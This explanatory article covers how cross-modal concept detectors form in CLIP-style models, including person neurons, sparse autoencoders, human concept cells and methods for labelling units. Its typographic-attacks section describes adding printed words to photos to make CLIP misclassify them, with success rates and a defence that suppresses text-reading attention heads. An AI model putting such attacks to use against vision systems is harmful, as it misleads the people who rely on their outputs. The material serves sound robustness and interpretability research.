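# How cross-modal concept detectors form in vision-language networks, from image clusters to named people

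## What is a cross-modal concept detector?

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a network to match pictures with captions. Early in training, one of its 55,296 output coordinates responded to a loose group of sports pictures but not to any matching words. Partway through, it responded to soccer in general, and by the end it responded most strongly to the soccer player Lionel Messi, in both photographs and text.

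A coordinate like this is a cross-modal concept detector, a single number inside a network that goes up when a particular concept is present, whether in an image or in words. ("Modality" means the type of input.) The training objective contains no list of people or sports, and it doesn't require the network to reserve a number for Messi. Explaining how such detectors form therefore has to start with what the objective does contain.

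### CLIP and its shared embedding

Sparse CLIP is a variant of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder takes in pixels; Radford and colleagues tried both ResNets, an older convolutional design, and vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches. The text encoder is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and takes in a caption as a sequence of word pieces. Each encoder produces a vector, and a linear projection (a single matrix multiplication) turns that vector into a fixed number of coordinates, the same number for both encoders. After the vectors are rescaled to length one, picture and caption are points in one space, called the shared embedding. Their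 dot product is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The original CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To collect them, the team searched for 500,000 terms, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. These titles presumably brought many famous names into the data. The team first trained the model to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow. Training it to match captions with pictures was easier, and made learning about four times as efficient as even predicting the caption's words without regard to order. According to Qin and colleagues, CLIP's image encoder has since become arguably the default for language models that accept pictures.

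### The contrastive loss, with three pairs

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$ and $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption. The loss, in the one-line form given by Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

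The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for picture $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right picture for caption $i$. The logit scale $t$ is a positive number that multiplies every similarity, and the model learns it along with its other weights.

Take a batch of three, with invented similarities:

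| | "Messi takes a free kick" | "A midfielder passes the ball" | "A dog runs on the beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of Messi | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Photo of the midfielder | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Photo of the dog | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Radford and colleagues started the scale at 1/0.07, or about 14.3. For the Messi photo, this gives scaled similarities of 4.29, 3.57 and 0.71. Their exponentials are 72.7, 35.6 and 2.0, so the three captions get probabilities of 0.66, 0.32 and 0.02. The right caption contributes −log 0.66, or 0.42, to the sum. The dog photo contributes only 0.05 because no wrong caption scores close to the right one. The loss averaged over all six terms (three pictures choosing captions, three captions choosing pictures) is 0.32, compared with log 3, or 1.10, if every option had equal probability.

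The training step lowers the similarity of each wrong pairing in proportion to the probability it received. For the Messi photo, it pushes the midfielder's caption away about 17 times as hard as the dog's. A larger scale makes this difference much larger. At 100, the highest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, the same gap of 0.05 gives the right caption odds of about 148 to 1 over the midfielder's, and the term drops to 0.007. If the midfielder's caption leads by 0.05 instead, the term is 5.0, compared with 1.1 at the starting scale. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have almost no effect on training and near misses have the most, so the model can learn from what Qin and colleagues call "increasingly challenging examples".

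Suppose one coordinate goes up for soccer pictures and soccer captions. It raises the similarity of both correct soccer pairs, which helps separate them from the dog, but it raises the similarity of the two mismatched soccer pairs just as much. Distinguishing Messi from the midfielder requires a feature that goes up for Messi's picture and Messi's name and stays low for the other player. Real batches contain many such cases. The original CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, each with about 1.07 billion wrong pairings. This is a reason to expect training to favor information that is both specific and shared between picture and text.

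CLIP's loss depends only on the dot products between embeddings, which don't change if all the image and text embeddings are rotated in the same way. A model that represents Messi with a single coordinate can therefore have exactly the same loss as one that spreads him across all of them, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect a Messi coordinate. Sparse CLIP forbids negative outputs, which rules out most rotations because they would make some outputs negative.

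The objective also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for a given image, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "usually noisy and imperfect". This assumption can fail for famous people. If a batch contains two photos of Messi, each photo counts as a mismatch for the other's caption. Their alternative, SigLIP, classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or mismatch instead of making the pairs in a batch compete, but it still labels each Messi photo a mismatch for the other's caption.

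### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A unit is one coordinate of a network's internal activity: an original neuron, an output coordinate, or a coordinate that researchers add to make the activity readable. A direction is a weighted combination of units. A feature is what a unit or direction responds to, though usage varies. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature" for a unit's numerical value and "concept" for the quality one would describe in words, such as "mentions dogs". It defines a feature as interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. In sparse models, where one unit ideally carries one feature, people use "feature" for both the unit and what it responds to, as in "the Messi feature".

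Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% not yet interpretable. A concept may also have no neuron of its own. OpenAI's summary of that work reports that CLIP could often recognise a photo as San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the concept was encoded as a direction in the network's activations, or in some more complicated way.

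One hypothesis for why this happens is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. For example, two units can represent three features, soccer, dogs and buildings, using directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first unit changes for all three features, so nobody could tell what it stands for from that unit alone. The information is still there as long as few features are active at once, but if all three are equally active, the vectors cancel to zero.

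A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover the directions. In the simplest version, from Cunningham and colleagues, it takes an activity vector $x$, encodes it as a longer list of coefficients $c$, and decodes that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=M^{\top}c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $M$ is one feature direction. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\alpha\|c\|_1$. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the coefficients, which keeps most of them at zero. In the toy case, the rows of $M$ are the three directions and $b$ is zero. The dog vector gives $Mx=(-\tfrac12, 1, -\tfrac12)$, ReLU leaves $(0,1,0)$, and the decoder returns the dog vector exactly. When soccer and dogs are both active, the coefficients are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, so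 the right features are active but at half strength.

Later versions usually give the encoder and decoder separate matrices, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and some keep only the K largest coefficients instead of penalising their sum. The features can be narrow. In small language models, Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active only on apostrophes, and others for apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "don't".

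Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. Peng and colleagues review a test on 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activity. They argue that SAEs are instead useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Finding out which detectors a network has formed is a task of that kind, though an SAE is itself a second trained network with its own errors.

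### Clusters, categories and entities

An image-only cluster is a feature that responds to a loose group of similar pictures but not to matching words. A category feature responds to one kind of thing, such as soccer or dogs. An entity detector responds most strongly to one particular person, place, character or brand, but usually not only to that entity. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, for example, also responds to ordinary spiders.

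A feature for a narrow category is still a category feature, not an entity feature. Sparse CLIP has a feature for the dog rose, a single species that includes many individual plants, whereas the Messi feature represents one person. A feature can also gain a response to text without becoming narrower. For example, a soccer feature could respond to pictures alone, or equally to pictures and the word "soccer". The Messi feature became narrower and also gained a response to text, and these two changes may have different causes.

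The modality score, from *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025), is a standard measure of the balance between a feature's responses to images and to text. It is the feature's average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A score of 1 means the feature responds only to images, 0 means only to text, and about 0.5 means both. Almost all the SAE features they extracted from four existing models scored near 0 or 1. A cross-modal feature should score about 0.5, but that score isn't sufficient evidence, because a unit that responded to pictures of dogs and to sentences about taxes would also score 0.5.

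### Two meanings of "multimodal"

The word came to this field from neuroscience. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites recordings by Quian Quiroga and colleagues from a neuron in a person's hippocampus that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, her written name, and her spoken name. The person saw the pictures and the written name, so only the spoken name came through a different sense, hearing.

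CLIP has the same ambiguity, and papers that use the word "multimodal" can report quite different findings. When Goh and colleagues say that a neuron responds to the text "spider", they mean an image with the word written in it. They studied only neurons inside the image encoder, so nothing typed into the text encoder can reach them. They mention the match with the text encoder as "an additional form of multimodality" and set it aside as an expected result of the training objective. Qin and colleagues mean that additional form, in which a coordinate of the shared embedding goes up both when the image encoder gets a picture and when the text encoder gets a string of words. Here, "cross-modal" has this second meaning.

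In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) distinguish "image text", a word rendered as a picture, from a "text string", which goes to the text encoder. In one experiment, they used only the image encoder to match photographs with pictures of the written class names. The matches were correct for 15.6% of photos on Places 365, a set of scene categories, and 10.6% on ImageNet, a set of 1,000 object categories. Chance is below 1% on both. The ordinary procedure, which uses the same class names as text strings, got 37.3% and 56.7%. So the image encoder connects a written word with the appearance of what it names, but much more weakly than the two encoders together connect a text string with a picture.

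Some of CLIP's apparent understanding of words is also just spelling. Given a picture of a written string and 20,000 candidate text strings, CLIP found the right one 76% of the time for real English words and 62% of the time for random letters, which have no meaning. Spelling is also a confound when testing for a person detector, because a photo of Messi from behind shows the name on his shirt. A unit could be responding to the player, the lettering or both, and none of these would show that it also responds to "Lionel Messi" as a text string.

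### Training time and network depth

Each time a trained CLIP model processes a picture, its weights stay fixed while the representation of the picture changes from layer to layer. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, while the highest layers, in OpenAI's description, organise images as "a loose semantic collection of ideas".

The Messi feature changed in a different way. It stayed at the same place in the network, coordinate 38195 of the output, while the weights feeding it changed. Qin and colleagues tracked it by comparing checkpoints, saved copies of the model, at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. Differences between layers are separate from changes during training, though both can look like a progression from the general to the specific. If a study of a finished network found that earlier layers detect soccer and later layers detect Messi, it would not show which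 the network learned first.

Training updates weights in place, so coordinate 38195 is the same coordinate at 3% of training and at the end, even if it has come to represent a different concept. Two SAEs trained separately on two checkpoints don't share a numbering. Researchers would first have to match their features, and they might fail to match one that had changed as much as this one.

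## What do person detectors in a trained CLIP model respond to?

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh and colleagues, is the first detailed account of person detectors in CLIP. It examines the image encoders of four CLIP models, only after training, and concentrates on a mid-sized one, RN50x4. In this section too, "text" means lettering in a picture.

They found such neurons in every CLIP model they examined. An earlier version, trained to generate text instead of matching pictures with captions, had features that seemed "pretty similar". This is an informal impression, but it suggests that objectives other than the contrastive loss can also produce person detectors.

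### The Spider-Man neuron

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in its layer, by looking at the pictures that activated each neuron most. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spider-themed icons, and an image of the word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics. Goh and colleagues compare it with a person detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier. That detector responds to photographs of faces in general, but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

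A tarantula, a Spider-Man costume and the printed word "spider" have almost no shapes or colours in common, but their captions are all likely to contain the word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that training a model to match pictures with text naturally leads to neurons that respond to all three. Language models learn features for topics, so either the text encoder has to give those features up or the image encoder has to build visual counterparts of them.

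The team audited 50 neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% interval of 64% to 88%. The interval accounts for the small sample, but not for the chance that other people would have judged the same neurons differently. "Interpretable" covers any recognisable subject, including colours, seasons and art styles, so the audit doesn't show how many neurons are person detectors.

The seemingly unrelated subjects that a polysemantic neuron in CLIP responds to often have something in common that may not be a coincidence. For example, one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which all begin with the same letters. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" suggests, as one possibility among several, that such a neuron is left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart.

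### The Donald Trump neuron

The pictures that activate a neuron most show only the top of its range. To study the full range of the Donald Trump neuron, Goh and colleagues divided its activations into equal steps and searched the dataset for a fixed number of pictures at each step. This can require checking millions of pictures, because extreme activations are rare. They then sorted about 650 pictures into categories by hand, without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron.

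"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" measured the activation of CLIP's Donald Trump neuron in standard deviations from zero, since the raw numbers have no natural unit. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the pictures were related to Trump. "Related" is a broad category, because the neuron responds to caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats as well as photographs.

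The 90% figure is the share of very strong activations that come from pictures of Trump. The share of Trump pictures that cause a very strong activation could be much lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million pictures include 1,000 of Trump, and that 100 pictures produce activations above 30 standard deviations, 92 of them of Trump. Then 92% of the pictures above that level show Trump, but only 9.2% of the Trump pictures reach it.

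A second experiment therefore started from people instead of activations. The team searched Google Images for each of eleven public figures along with the phrase "giving a speech at a microphone", removed photos that didn't show the face clearly, and took the neuron's median activation for each person. Using the same kind of scene for everyone makes it less likely that the neuron was responding to the podium or the crowd. Trump's photos activated it most, while photos of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, activated it more weakly.

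Some subjects, including rap musicians, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags, drove the Trump neuron's value below zero before the ReLU step. Only four of the 650 labelled pictures related to black and gay rights, so the team collected the top ten search results for each of those two subjects. Most of these pictures produced values roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The negative values help show what the neuron's input weights have learned, but ReLU replaces them with zero, so later layers receive the same signal for a rainbow flag as for any other picture that fails to activate the neuron.

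### Topics and combinations

A "grandmother neuron" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one person, such as your grandmother. Goh and colleagues avoid the term because their neurons also respond to associated things. The Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and the Hitler neuron responds to Nazi symbols and, more loosely, to German food. They prefer to think of each neuron as "the visual version of a topic feature", which is a feature that activates for words that tend to belong together. They describe a person neuron as responding to a range of associated things, and most strongly to the person.

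If a neuron works like this, a moderate activation is ambiguous. The Trump neuron might respond equally to a clear photo of Pence and to a picture only faintly connected to Trump. The model needs other neurons to tell these apart, and it needs them even more for the large majority of people it recognises, who have no neuron of their own. Pence is one of these people, and the Trump neuron's weaker response to him is part of the combination that represents him. Which people get a neuron varies between models, and Trump was the only person for whom the team found one in every model.

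The way these neurons connect to captions explains how combinations can work. Let $x$ be the list of neuron activations for a picture and $y$ the text encoder's vector for a caption. If we ignore where things are in the picture, the score for the pair is approximately

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{x^{\top}Wy}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given caption, $Wy$ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and the score adds up the neurons' activations according to those weights. A caption that names Pence can therefore score highly without a Pence neuron, as long as it puts weight on the right mixture of other neurons.

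"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" uses emotions as its examples, because English has many more words for emotions than the image encoder has neurons for them. "I feel jealous" puts most of its weight on a success neuron and a grumpy neuron, and "intimate" on a soft smile and a heart, with a negative weight on sickness. Because the formula is approximate, the paper also tests it directly. For each emotion, artificially raising the activation of the neuron with the largest weight while the model processed a blank image increased the score for the emotion word.

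Small combinations of neurons carry a lot of information. A classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories that used only three neurons per category on average had the right answer among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. That is poor by modern standards, but far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. So if CLIP has no neuron dedicated to a person, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't recognise them.

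### Typographic attacks

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and was using text to classify images. He proposed testing this with typographic attacks, in which writing added to a picture or an object, even just a handwritten label, can make the model classify it by the text.

In a systematic test, the team printed a short text eight times, at fixed positions, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's features, so the text encoder had no part in the result. Without the added text, 74.2% of the probe's classifications were correct. They counted an attack as successful if the text changed the probe's top choice to the target class.

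| Target class | Added text | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team found "shark" by trying short class names one after another, and the other three by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text. For example, OpenAI describes a finance neuron, number 1330, that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". The attack exploits that overlap to make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

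This is good evidence that objects and writing activate some of the same units. The probe learned to recognize piggy banks from photographs, so if dollar signs make it predict "piggy bank", they must change some of the same features that piggy banks do. It is weaker evidence about any single neuron, because the added text changes many neurons at once. A stricter test would add the text while holding the finance neuron at its original level, to see whether the attack still worked.

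These neurons are also sensitive to spelling. Goh and colleagues rendered words as pictures and compared the activations. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", and those of "Xbox" included both "Playstation" and "Lightbox". For scripts such as Arabic and Chinese, they found no case where the model connected a written word with its meaning. It only recognised the script and activated the neuron for the matching region.

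In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated reading from object recognition inside five CLIP models with vision transformers. They looked for the attention heads that deal mainly with lettering. (Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between parts of the input.) They then stopped those heads from passing information from the image patches to the vector that summarises the picture.

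On average, the models correctly classified 81.5% of ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, but only 57.7% of photographs, also from 100 categories, to which an image editor had added misleading words. Suppressing the selected heads raised accuracy on the altered photographs to 76.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by only 0.4 points. Much of the reading therefore happens in components that contribute little to ordinary object recognition. A Spider-Man neuron could still respond to both a costume and a word, because a unit near the output can combine information from separate components. But Liu and colleagues examined heads in transformers, not the neurons of the older convolutional model, so they haven't shown that the Spider-Man neuron works this way.

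### Human concept cells

Recordings from people with severe epilepsy inspired the name "multimodal neuron". Surgeons implant electrodes in these patients to find where their seizures start, and researchers can record from individual cells through fine wires at the electrode tips. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight such patients. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

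Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture triggered a response, the researchers later showed three to eight different pictures of the same subject, six times each. Of the 993 units recorded, 343 were single neurons and the rest were mixed signals from several neighbouring cells. Of all 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. That subject was a person for 38 of the 51.

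One neuron in the human brain fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, averaging nearly five spikes per showing, and hardly fired otherwise. Another fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs, drawings and lettering in a very similar way. But only eight of the 132 responsive units in the human recordings responded to both a subject and its written name.

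A larger study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026), also found this to be the less common case. It recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the 2005 study's, which was based on all responsive units. The CLIP audit provides no matching figure because it didn't count how many person neurons respond to a name.

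Human neurons also respond to associated people. The Oprah Winfrey neuron fired, more weakly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series Friends. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues similarly found a neuron for Friends that responds to Aniston, but they found none for Aniston herself.

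Like the CLIP researchers, Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued against grandmother cells, noting that some of their units responded to two different people. They also pointed out that if each cell responded to only one subject, half an hour of testing would be very unlikely to find that subject. The group later estimated that millions of cells respond to each concept and that each cell responds to dozens of concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*.

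Human and CLIP neurons are less alike in how strongly they respond. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed each picture or name 30 times so that they could compare responses statistically. Most cells were close to all-or-none, either responding at about full strength or staying at their resting level. When a cell responded to two pictures of the same person, the strengths differed significantly in only 20% of pairs. The figure was 35% for a picture and a written name, and only 14% for two different people. CLIP's Trump neuron is much more graded, and its responses to Pence and Bannon are well below its peak. Human neurons can be graded too, as with the Winfrey neuron's weaker response to Goldberg.

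Human cells can also respond to more kinds of input, including spoken names. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes an amygdala neuron that fired for a picture of a banana, its smell and the written word. Some cells respond even without relevant input. Niediek and colleagues had patients learn a story told in pictures and then recall it. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared, while the patient was trying to remember what came next. A CLIP neuron cannot do this because it responds only to the picture the encoder is processing.

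These cells start firing about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is too late for object recognition, according to Quanta Magazine. They therefore probably don't do the recognising, and many researchers think they help to form memories. CLIP's neurons, by contrast, help compute the embedding from the pixels, so changing them changes what the model recognises.

*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) reports that neurons can also start responding to a new person in less than a day or two. Part of the evidence, according to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, is that five neurons responded to members of the research team, whom the patients had never met before the study. A trained CLIP model's weights stay the same no matter how many images of a new face it processes.

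Neuroscientists also disagree about whether these cells encode identity at all. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, challenge the classical view that the response is independent of visual features. They argue that a cell responds to a region in a space of visual features, and so fires for several people whose faces resemble each other. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* extends the idea to objects, using 500 pictures from 50 ImageNet categories. Its feature space comes from the last convolutional layer of an artificial neural network, the same kind of layer that Goh and colleagues studied in CLIP.

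Some of the original evidence fits either account. One unit reported in 2005 responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The unit may have responded to the temple because the patient believed it was the Opera House, or because of the visual resemblance that caused the mistake. Its response to the written words "Sydney Opera" is harder to explain by resemblance.

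Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) defend the identity view in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*. They object that the feature-based study they examined showed each picture only once and set a low threshold for a response, so many of its responses could be false positives. They add that people whose faces are close together in a feature space may also be conceptually connected. They describe a cell that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name, and also for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone. All three appeared in the Rocky films, so a cell for the whole cast should have responded to Stallone too. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the pattern to an association the patient had learned from experience.

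## How are such units found and tested?

Researchers usually choose a set of units, collect the images and words that activate each one most, name each unit, and then test whether the name fits.

### Choosing the units

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network's individual neurons are a sensible place to look for concepts. They replaced the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that had been trained to recognise scenes, with 256 random mixtures of those units. The new layer carried the same information, but its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual neurons can therefore be much easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of them.

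In Sparse CLIP, the units are the 55,296 output coordinates. Qin and colleagues trained two large versions. In the sparser one, which contains the Messi feature, 87.7% of coordinates responded to at least two of 800,000 test images. That leaves about 48,500 features, too many to name by hand.

### Top examples and a list of words

Qin and colleagues put 98,619 words through the text encoder and 80,000 random pictures through the image encoder. The pictures came from MetaCLIP, the image-text collection they had used for training. For each feature, they recorded the words and pictures that produced the highest values and used the top words to name it. The top pictures for the "dog" feature, for example, include realistic photos, abstract logos and lettering. For most features, the top words and top pictures matched well.

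This agreement between the words and the pictures is evidence that a feature is cross-modal, because they reach it through different encoders. Methods for ordinary vision networks can't provide this evidence because they have to infer a unit's name from the pictures, so a good name doesn't show that the unit responds to words.

The method can find only what is in its samples. If a person appears in one of every 100,000 pictures, a sample of 80,000 has about a 45% chance of containing no picture of them. Neuroscientists have the same problem. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) warns that studies using hundreds or thousands of stimuli may miss what a neuron responds to best.

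The word list is a tighter limit. Qin and colleagues took the first word of each group of synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, and added 20,000 common English words. The common words come from a list ordered by frequency in a huge collection of text, according to npm's *word list google*. Neither source was designed to cover people's names. If a person's name is missing, the detector for that person is labeled with the best available word, which might be a sport, a country or "beard". A count of person detectors based on these labels would therefore probably be too low.

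Even a name on the list can be ambiguous. Partway through training, one Sparse CLIP feature was labeled "gosling" but had become a detector for the actor Ryan Gosling. Dictionaries presumably include the word because it means a young goose. An actor's surname with no other meaning might not have been on the list.

### Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

Network Dissection was the first method to label individual units automatically. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to particular objects, parts, materials and so on. For each unit, the method marks the places where activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. It then compares those places with the pixels labelled for each concept, treating the unit as an attempt at 1,197 separate labelling tasks. The score is the intersection over union:

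$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels marked by both the unit and the label}}{\text{pixels marked by either}}$$

If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the "dog" labels cover 1,500, and 500 are in both, the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The method labels each unit with its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of these labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit for a concept missing from Broden will score badly even if it detects that concept clearly. Broden's labels are general words such as "cat" and "leg", so the method couldn't identify a Messi detector.

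Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the hand-marked pixels with a trained CLIP model. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores every test image against every word on a list, so each word has one score per image.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records the unit's activation for each.
3. The unit gets the word whose scores best match its activations.

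The method's accuracy depends heavily on how the third step measures the match. The researchers tested it on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one class. With 1,000 class names to choose from, matching by plain cosine similarity gave the correct name for 15.9% of units, compared with 95% for their preferred measure, which uses only the 100 pictures that activate the unit most.

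The accuracy of the labels also depends on the word list. The average similarity between the chosen label and the true class name, where an exact match scores 1, was 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names, 0.53 with 20,000 common words and 0.42 with 3,000. The test images don't have to include the concept. CLIP-Dissect gave the right breed to 46 of 118 dog-breed units using images with no dogs in them.

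Another risk of using CLIP-Dissect on a CLIP model is that the labeling model may share the mistakes of the model under study. If both confuse a written word with the object it names, an incorrect label will look right.

### What top examples hide

Oikarinen and Weng also looked beyond the strongest activations of some of the most interpretable units, sampling pictures from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many pictures in the wider ranges were only slightly related to the labels.

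This doesn't necessarily mean the labels were wrong. If only 40 of 80,000 pictures show Messi, the top 1% contains 800 pictures, so even a perfect Messi detector must have other things in it. It is therefore important to know how strongly those other pictures activate the detector. Sorting pictures by activation level, as Goh and colleagues did for the Trump neuron, helps to show this, but the top ten pictures alone don't.

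*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scored unit names on the full range of activations. Crowd workers marked which pictures contained the named concept, and the score was the correlation between their answers and the unit's activation. The researchers compared five labelling methods on 100 units from each of two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. Two methods built on large language models averaged 0.12. The researchers think this is partly because those methods use only the images that activate a unit most and produce names that are too specific.

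Even the best correlation, 0.19, accounts for only about 4% of the variation in activation. The crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which probably lowered all the scores. The units came from ordinary classifiers, and Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods based on language models to do better on SAE features, which tend to have fewer unrelated meanings.

### Labelling with generative models

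Researchers still commonly name units by showing a large model the images that activate them most. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 names each feature from its 25 most activating images. Such a model can suggest a person's name without a word list, but the name is still based only on the images that activate the feature most strongly.

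Other methods test the names they propose. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a name for a unit, an image generator makes five pictures of the named concept, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the name's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another name, and the process runs for ten rounds. For one unit, the name from the starting vocabulary was "pool table", but "weightlifting" activated it more. On average, 25% of the concepts that *LINE* found were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

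On one standard classifier, LINE scored 0.97 on AUC, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. AUC is the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than a random picture does. A label that is too narrow can easily score well on this test. If a unit detects soccer in general but is labeled "Lionel Messi", generated pictures of Messi would still activate it far more than random pictures of kitchens and dogs, so the wrong label would score near 1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes AUC among several common measures that fail basic checks and shouldn't be used alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report correlations with activations on real images, where LINE again has the highest overall score.

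A better comparison uses pictures that are similar to the top examples but barely activate the unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that detects cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so a labeller given only the top pictures may call it a cat unit. For each top picture, the method finds the most similar picture for which the unit's activation is below average, such as a cat without a carton. A vision-language model is then given both sets and describes what appears only in the top pictures. The resulting labels were more specific and predicted the units' responses better.

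### The modality score

A name doesn't show how a feature divides its activity between images and text, but the modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues does. If $\bar a_{\text{img}}$ is the feature's mean activation over a set of images and $\bar a_{\text{txt}}$ its mean over a set of texts, then

$$\text{modality score}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{img}}}{\bar a_{\text{img}}+\bar a_{\text{txt}}}$$

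A feature with a mean activation of 0.6 on images and 0.2 on text scores 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so three quarters of its average activation comes from images.

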